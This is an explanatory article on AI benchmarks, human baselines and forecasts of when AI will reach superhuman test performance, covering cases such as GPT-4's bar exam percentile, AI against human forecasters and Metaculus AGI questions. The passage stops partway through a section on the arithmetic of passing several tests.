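# When AI will pass tests at a superhuman level: the forecasts and the measured progress

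## Tests, scores and forecasts

Many AI researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect AI systems to do better than people on nearly any test soon. In March 2024, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought it might take as little as five years, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024), an account by SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted his talk. By November 2026, the press was quoting experts who thought that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, might arrive within a year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

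Forecasts for related milestones differ by more than twenty years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human AI researchers. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, in 2050. The gap is partly disagreement and partly the result of the two groups forecasting different events, under different assumptions, half a year apart. In a review for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that differing definitions explain much of the apparent dispute across the field, but that people with similar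 training who look at the same data still reach very different dates.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to measuring sticks and standardized tests.

Take an invented benchmark of ten questions about a railway timetable. Each question has one number as its answer, such as the minutes a traveler must wait for a connection. The scoring rule gives one point for the exact number and nothing for a near miss. A more generous rule, with half a point for an answer within five minutes, would raise most scores without any change in ability. Many tasks have no single right answer, and scoring them takes more work. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from real freelance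 projects, human graders compare the AI's product with a human's, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

The timetable test has a ceiling of ten points. If the answer key has one mistake, a flawless candidate gets nine, so the practical ceiling can be lower than the official one. The floor may also be above zero. If each question had four options, blind guessing would earn 2.5 points on average, which is the 25% random baseline that Epoch AI mentions for tests of this kind. Once the best systems all score nine or ten, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated. It still separates weak systems from strong ones, but it doesn't measure how far the strong ones exceed it.

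Comparing an AI system with people requires a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same questions under stated conditions. Suppose fifty ordinary adults average six points out of ten, twelve railway dispatchers average 8.5, and the best dispatcher gets all ten. An AI system that gets eight scores higher than the average adult and lower than the average dispatcher. Whether it is "better than humans" depends on which humans the writer means, and on whether they had a calculator and enough time.

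Luck also affects scores on a test this short. A system with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly averages eight points, but it scores seven or fewer in about one run out of three. Longer tests and repeated runs reduce this noise.

The rule for counting repeated attempts can change a test score far more than luck does. Suppose a system has an even chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and makes five independent attempts at each. If only the first attempt counts, its expected score is 5 out of 10. If one correct attempt in five is enough, its chance on each question is 1 − 0.5⁵, about 97%, and its expected score is 9.7. If all five attempts must be correct, the chance falls to 0.5⁵, about 3%, and the expected score is 0.3. Researchers commonly use the first-attempt score, written "pass@1", which Forward Future's *Benchmarks in Artificial Intelligence* defines as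 the probability that the first answer is correct. Accepting one correct attempt in five suits work where wrong answers are easy to spot and discard. Requiring all five to be correct matters more to anyone who has to rely on the system unsupervised.

A model's score also depends on the tools it can use. A language model alone only produces text. To let it search the web, run a calculation or open a file, engineers wrap it in a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. On the timetable test, a model that can write and run a short program may get every sum right when the model alone would make mistakes. The score also depends on how long the model may work on an answer, though Epoch AI reports that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, which means that each doubling of effort adds about the same number of points. A published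 score therefore measures a model together with its set-up, and set-ups vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an attempt to put many benchmarks on one scale, draws partly on results from outside sources, and those sources generally did not use the same scaffold for every model.

### What a timeline forecast states

A timeline forecast is a spread of probability over dates. When a headline gives one year, somebody has picked a single number out of that spread, and it matters which. Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone, as a forecaster might write it down at the end of 2026:

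| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the period's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 75% |
| 2036–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The median is the date at which the running total in the last column passes 50%, here in the second half of 2030. The forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that date as to come later or not at all. The 25–75% range runs from 2028, when the total passes 25%, to the end of 2035, and contains half of the probability. A well-judged range of this kind should miss half the time, so a milestone reached in 2027 or 2040 would not by itself show that the forecast was poor. Judging whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow or too wide takes many settled forecasts.

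The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, though the forecaster gives it only a 20% chance. It falls three years before the median because the distribution is lopsided. A milestone that nobody has reached yet cannot arrive before today, but it can be delayed indefinitely, so the probability is often concentrated in the next few years and then declines over decades. Forecasters seldom report an average date because this long tail can include a chance that the milestone is never reached, which has no year to average.

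Real forecasts have this shape, with a longer tail toward later dates. Metaculus is a website that collects probabilities from volunteers and combines them. In September 2025, its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027 and a 25–75% range from January 2026 to May 2030. The range started 15 months before the median and ended 37 months after it, and the combined forecast included a 2.2% probability of a date after 2200.

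Confusing a forecast's mode, its most likely year, with its median has caused public confusion at least once. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their most likely year when they published it in April 2025, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When the group published a new model, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with new median figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their medians later by then, but the comparison exaggerated the change.

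A scenario is even more specific than a most likely year, because its writers have to choose one outcome at every step. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the scenario assigns to its AI systems. Even if every step is more likely than not, the scenario as a whole soon becomes improbable. Five independent steps with a 60% chance each have only about an 8% chance of all happening.

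In a survey, each person gives a probability distribution or a few points on one, and the organizers usually report the middle answer, so "the median expert says 2040" means that half of the experts named an earlier year and half a later one. A range around that figure can show either how unsure a typical member is or how much the members disagree. Ten people who are each certain of a different year can produce the same chart as ten people who all give the same wide range. Survey organizers also tend to report separate results for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. That record is mostly on world events, and Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes them as having the best track record on geopolitics.

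### Criteria and conditions

Forecasters write resolution criteria to define beforehand what would count as the event, so that a forecast can be settled. For its 2050 question, the Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The event counts as having happened when more than half of the panel's members agree that such a system exists.

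The 2027 milestone of Lifland and colleagues is narrower than the panel's AGI. It concerns only AI research, and the system need not be sold. It could arrive in 2027 and the panel's AGI many years later, so both forecasts could be sound. But the different definitions explain only part of the gap. The same forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and that milestone is similar enough to the panel's that the two groups do disagree.

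Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasts often conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when its effects appear in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right. They also point out that forecasting sites need conditions that someone can verify, and these usually describe less than what people mean by AGI. Less demanding conditions can be met sooner, so these sites probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions.

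Forecasts with vague criteria are harder to check. The AI company Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out how to check this. Some of the company's wording ("we expect") suggests a probability above 50%, but the wording is inconsistent. Parts of the prediction would be hard to judge even with good information, and outsiders might have to wait for the evidence if the company did not release its strongest systems.

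Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies did substantially hold development back, the forecast would not apply, so a later arrival would not count against it. The resolution criteria should also define how large a slowdown counts as substantial. If slowdowns have any real chance of happening, such a date is earlier than the same forecaster's unconditional date would be, because it leaves out the cases where a slowdown delays progress. Readers who want to know what will actually happen have to include those cases.

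The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (half of 80%) than to 50%. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.

Some forecasts are designed to compare outcomes under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives panel members' estimates of yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the experts think the speed of AI progress matters, though neither estimate predicts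 that speed. For someone choosing a policy, this difference may be more useful than a date.

### Where the dates come from

Forecasters arrive at their dates in three main ways. They can combine people's predictions from surveys, standing panels, forecasting sites or betting markets. They can fit a curve to past measurements, such as benchmark scores, and extend it to see when it will cross a chosen level. Or they can model how computing power, research effort and AI's own contribution to research drive progress, then run the model many times with different assumptions. Many published dates mix these methods, and forecasters often adjust a model's output by their own judgment before publishing it.

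## What counts as a superhuman score

People who call a score superhuman often leave out the human baseline. On the timetable test, an AI system with nine points beats both the average adult (six) and the average dispatcher (8.5). The best dispatcher already has full marks, so only a harder test could show whether a system is better. On that harder test, a team of dispatchers who check each other's work would probably beat any one of them. A system that scores 8.5 in two seconds gives no better answers than the average dispatcher, who needs half an hour, but some writers would call it superhuman for its speed or low cost.

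"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, a typical expert, the best individual or the best team, or it can mean equally good but far cheaper or faster. It can also refer to one skill or to nearly all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, which excludes a program that only plays Go. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats beyond any group of people, and includes speed as one way a system might outperform them.

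### A ladder of percentiles

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known attempt to put these meanings in order. It ranks AI systems by percentile, the share of people in a comparison group who do worse than the system.

| Level | Required performance | Examples for a single task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
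| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | The chess program Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold |

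Morris and colleagues count only their top level as superhuman, so a system can do better than 99 out of 100 skilled people and still not qualify. Other writers are less strict. *From AGI to ASI* describes AlphaGo as superhuman in its domain, while Morris and colleagues place it one level lower. The AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects in 2050 must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. That corresponds roughly to the Expert level, two levels below superhuman.

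The levels are also harder to reach than they look because they compare a system with "skilled adults". For a task such as writing in English, that group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Most people know no Portuguese, so a system that translates it worse than two thirds of the people who know the language would still do better than nearly everyone on Earth. But it would not reach the Competent level. The same system would look outstanding against a broader baseline. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers propose using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult".

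Morris and colleagues require a general system to perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks before it qualifies for that level. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall. They did not propose a benchmark or specify what proportion of tasks a system must master.

The top level is hard to verify because nobody can test 100% of people. If a system beats all twenty people in a random sample, that is only weak evidence that it ranks above the 95th percentile, because a system at the 95th percentile would do the same 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To show with 95% confidence that it ranks above the 99th percentile, it would have to beat about 300 randomly chosen people without a loss. Even that would be little evidence that it could beat the best person alive. The claim is easier to support in chess, which has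 a world ranking, unlike most skills, so a program can play the strongest known players directly.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute about a comparison group began on March 14, 2023, when OpenAI launched its AI model GPT-4. The company announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become attorneys, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which gives half its points for multiple-choice questions and half for written work.

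Converting a score of 298 to a percentile requires a distribution of human scores, which the organization that writes the exam does not publish. OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its percentile figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that the closest thing to a source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. The footnote mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The charts available online came mainly from Illinois, whose February 2019 chart placed a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

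February is an unusual month for the bar exam. Most graduates take it in July, and the majority of those who come in February have already failed once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, so the same 298 points look better in February than in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

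| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure comes from another Illinois chart. No chart existed for first-time test takers, so Martínez estimated one. First-timers averaged 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half, according to official data. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the average for the whole exam should be about 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. On this curve, GPT-4's score is about ten points above the average and higher than the scores of 62% of first-timers.

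The last row can be calculated from the one above it. GPT-4 beats 62% of first-timers, but about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common passing score. Excluding them leaves 69% of first-timers, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69 percentage points, or 45% of those who pass. Martínez's abstract gives about 48%, which is the value in his conversion table for a score of 300.

These estimates have weaknesses too, since two of the four rows depend on the assumed bell curve and, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected the lower percentile. But the case against the February group does not depend on the bell curve. People who hear "top 10% of test takers" will imagine a normal year's candidates, and the July chart is clearly the better guide for them. The people who passed are the closest group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and GPT-4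 was slightly below the middle of that group overall and far below it in writing.

Martínez also checked the score of 298. Repeating the multiple-choice half gave 75.6% correct answers, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The score on the written half was less certain because the grading had departed from the official procedure. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. On the exam's scale, those results are about 150 and 164 points out of 200, which place GPT-4 at the 64th percentile of first-timers and in the high 80s. The choice of prompt could therefore change the result about as much as the choice of comparison group.

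By the standard of Morris and colleagues, GPT-4 is not superhuman compared with any of the four groups. It was much faster than people, however. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (David Alexander, 2024) recounts that GPT-4 reportedly finished in six minutes, while human candidates have twelve hours. Most of the progress between models also remains after the correction. GPT-3.5, the previous model, was at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, sixty percentile points below GPT-4.

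### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting world events is a more recent example, and it is hard to give a single verdict on it. The Metaculus Cup is the Metaculus site's most popular tournament for human forecasters. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026). In September 2026 an AI system won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). If the baseline is the best human entrant in an open tournament, AI forecasting was superhuman by that month.

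A different baseline gives a different answer for almost the same period. Metaculus also runs a series called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. This is a statistical tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

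A tie does not prove that the teams are equal, since random variation could mask a modest difference. Humans did somewhat better in the individual ranking. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, even though 274 bots took part, giving them many more chances of a lucky season. Professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

Much of the difference between the two verdicts probably comes from which humans the AI was compared with. Anyone can enter the cup, and many entrants hardly take part. In the spring cup, according to the post *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, in the lower half. The summer winner finished above the committed entrants too, though winning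 one tournament also takes some luck. During the summer cup, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head contests.

A team of professionals is harder to beat than a typical member because averaging several good forecasts tends to cancel out their separate mistakes. But averaging helps only if the members are good. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while the ten best bots almost matched them.

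ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adds two more baselines, the general public and superforecasters. By October 2025, AI systems had passed the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Whether AI forecasting counted as superhuman in late 2025 therefore depended on the baseline. By July 2026, the institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters too.

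Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects to part of the July finding. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions. Copying that price is a good strategy. As of August 11, 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten it, after Dominus adjusted for the luck expected among that many forecasters. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. Two forecasters who stay near the market price will get similar scores even if one would be much better without it, so parity on these questions is weak evidence of equal skill. The objection does not apply to questions without a market price.

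There is little dispute that AI systems forecast faster and for less money than people do. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For someone who needs a thousand forecasts within a week, an AI system that only matches human accuracy is far better than any human team.

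### How human baselines go wrong

Both disputes involved large groups of people who had a reason to try hard. Many baselines come instead from small studies run for one benchmark, and these can mislead in more basic ways.

The average score of a small group is uncertain. If individual dispatchers' scores on the timetable test have a standard deviation of one point, the average of twelve dispatchers has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. With three dispatchers it is about 1.1 points, so an AI system that scores one point above their average may be no better than dispatchers in general. Baselines that use the best person's score also tend to be easier to beat when fewer people are tested, because the top score tends to rise with the size of the group.

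Effort is harder to measure. A participant paid a flat fee earns more per hour by guessing quickly, and a volunteer may lose interest, as most entrants in the spring Metaculus Cup seem to have done. Boredom does not lower an AI system's score. Paying for accuracy or excluding people who rush will usually raise the human score and shrink the machine's lead. But if researchers exclude too many people, the remaining group may be much better than the group they say they tested, which would make the human score too high.

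People also disagree about time limits and tools, partly because it isn't obvious what would be fair. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. The comparison may still be uneven. On the bar exam, neither GPT-4 nor the human test-takers could consult books, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it was effectively taking an open-book exam. Time limits can favor either side, because people read slowly but can use extra time to check their work.

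Equal conditions are also sometimes the wrong goal. Morris and colleagues consider how to judge the safety of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a person driving an old car without modern safety aids wouldn't help a buyer much, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has those aids. By the same reasoning, the baseline for an AI lawyer might be a lawyer with a legal database, or a lawyer with last year's AI. The best human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, according to de Neufville, so a forecasting contest between people and bots in 2026 is partly a contest between AI with human supervision and AI without it.

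Readers can allow for many of these problems if researchers report what they did. Wei and colleagues published recommendations and a reporting checklist for human baselines in 2025 (listed in *Evaluation Cards*, 2026). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. Reporting fell short of the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

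### Tasks that no person has completed

Some tests have no human score, or one that is hard to compare with an AI system's. The First Proof Project tests AI systems on research problems in mathematics that people have solved but not yet published. For the version described in its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most twelve pages, and the organizers chose ten. Each AI system had one attempt at each problem, and about thirty expert referees graded the results without knowing who had written them. In a sense the human score is ten out of ten, since somebody had solved every problem, but the solvers were different people, each working on a problem of their own choosing. An AI system that solved six would score lower than this group but might still do better than any one mathematician who attempted all ten.

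Open problems have no human baseline. AI systems solved a number of open mathematical problems in 2026, and people could confirm the results without a human score because a proof can be checked on its own. Other tasks are harder to judge without a comparison. When developers have no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and to offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts.

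Morris and colleagues treat abilities that people fundamentally lack as superhuman by definition. One example is communicating with animals by analyzing their vocalizations and brain waves. Solving an open problem is a less certain case, because the problem may be open only because few people have tried it. If hundreds of specialists had sought a proof for fifty years, finding one is strong evidence that a system can do something the best people could not. The evidence is weaker if one mathematician posed the conjecture and abandoned it after a week, since any good graduate student might have proved it in a month.

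## Forecasts about a fixed list of tests

One way to forecast superhuman scores is to list tests and ask when AI will pass all of them. Jensen Huang made a forecast of this kind at Stanford on March 1, 2024, when asked how long it would take to build computers that think like people. He said the answer depends on the definition, but he expected AGI soon if it means the ability to pass human tests, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (2024). In a longer quotation in TechCentral, he proposed listing every test you can imagine and giving the list to the computer industry. He guessed that in five years "we'll do well on every single one".

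Huang's forecast points to March 2029. SIEPR reports it as "as little as five years", which would make 2029 an early date rather than a best guess. Huang gave no probability and did not say what "do well" means. His examples were professional exams. He said AI could already pass the bar exam and would eventually pass specialized medical licensing exams too. On an exam with a pass mark, doing well may just mean passing. GPT-4 passed the bar exam comfortably but scored slightly below the middle of the people who pass.

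The forecast also depends on which tests are on the list. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Researchers wrote both benchmarks after Huang spoke, so neither counts if his list closed in March 2024. If anyone may add tests until 2029, the industry also has to keep up with people who write new tests precisely because AI fails them.

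Huang has a commercial interest in this forecast, because companies that expect fast progress buy more chips and Nvidia had an estimated 80% or more of the AI chip market at the time. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake. Huang also knew the hardware well. In the same talk, he expected the computing power of AI systems to grow a millionfold in about ten years, or roughly fourfold every year.

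Two years later Huang said that AGI had already arrived, but he was using a different definition. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could, within five to twenty years, start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said in March 2026, noting that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep that value. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On September 6, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Neither remark settles Huang's 2024 forecast, which was about tests and still has more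 than two years to run.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions that replace Huang's open list with a few named tests. The question on "weakly general AI" opened in January 2020. It asks for one software system that can do all of the following, each of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as human in a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
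| Winograd sentences | Do well on a set of language puzzles that turn on common sense |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari video game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on this test. A Winograd sentence has a pronoun that readers need background knowledge to interpret. In "the piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano, but if "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" means the door.

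By early 2026, the game seemed to be the only test left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reproduces a February 14 post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to pass every test, but that is probably a small obstacle for these three, since a newer model can usually do what its predecessors did. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem. Developers seldom publish a full list of what they trained on, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a high-scoring model qualifies.

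Montezuma's Revenge is difficult because the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a general model that can read images, on seven such Atari games without training it on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly identified the need to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. Programs built for Atari games are better at carrying out moves than at working out what a game requires. An essay on a personal site, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, argues that GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 together met the spirit of the question by 2020. The question remains open because nobody has shown one unified system that also learns the game in under 100 hours.

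The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions, and 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. A model that can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game might well manage Montezuma's Revenge too, if it can also time its jumps. The forecast date also depends partly on whether someone runs the test within the limit on playing time and announces the result, and AI companies have little to gain from testing their models on a 1980s video game.

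Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posed a more demanding question in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a prediction market, gives the conditions in full:

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | Pass as human for two hours, with text, images and audio, before judges who have instructions to expose it |
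| Model car | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| MMLU | Answer at least 75% correctly in every subject of this broad multiple-choice exam, and average at least 90% |
| APPS | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in this benchmark with its first answer |

Here too, one system must do everything. It has to be integrated enough to explain its answers on the exam, for instance, or to report its progress while it builds the car, so a bundle of separate specialist programs doesn't qualify. Such a rule matters because a reader who credits one model with everything its maker's models can do will overrate it. The AGI Society's report gives a good example. Within days of the Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid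 flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had only formalized and verified it.

MMLU and APPS are now the easier half of this list. Leading models have averaged over 90% on MMLU since about 2024, but requiring 75% in every subject is stricter, because a few errors in one subject's answer key can lower even a flawless system's score. Many tests of this type are close to saturated. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, removed three widely used ones from its index in early 2026 because top models had largely mastered them. The two-hour Turing test may be within reach, but it requires a well-organized trial with skilled judges. Assembling the model car is the most likely obstacle, because it is the only physical task on either list and success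 at exams or programming does little to help a robot place small parts.

The question can also resolve without anyone running all four tests, if either the developers make a confident and credible statement that their system meets the conditions or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides so by majority vote. Huang's "AGI has arrived" did not qualify because he did not mention these conditions. The question was still open after November 10, 2026.

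### How the dates moved

Metaculus forecasters have changed their predictions by decades. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early medians, and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* adds one from February 2021. Longterm Wiki's copy of the general AI question has the figure for March 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
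|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | February 7, 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
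| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |
| After November 10, 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 | Metaculus |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the two medians moved earlier by about 17 and 26 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, and The Decoder gives advances in language models as the probable cause. The conditions had not changed, but forecasters had seen one kind of system make progress on several of the tests at once.

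After that the dates stopped moving steadily in one direction. In 2023 the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026. That month passed with the question still open, and by mid-to-late 2026 the median was about 20 months later. On Mollick's count AI had passed three of the four tests and only an old video game remained, so the delay doesn't mean that AI progress fell 20 months behind expectations. The median for general AI moved more than three years later during 2025, then returned to within two weeks of its early 2025 estimate, a date that is now nearly two years closer.

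The ranges are still wide. In the 2026 snapshot that covers both questions, the middle half of the probability ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

In the same snapshot, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives about January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, the forecasters expected superintelligence before a system that can hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car. Adding medians is a rough method, and 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But many forecasters may also expect the robotics test to lag behind everything else. Others may be forecasting their own idea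 of AGI and paying little attention to the listed conditions, in which case the dates are weaker evidence of when AI will pass the tests than they appear to be.

### The arithmetic of passing every test

Passing every test on a list is usually harder than passing any one of them. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by the end of a given year. If the tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the others, the chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they depend on each other completely, AI passes all of them or none, and the chance stays at 80%.

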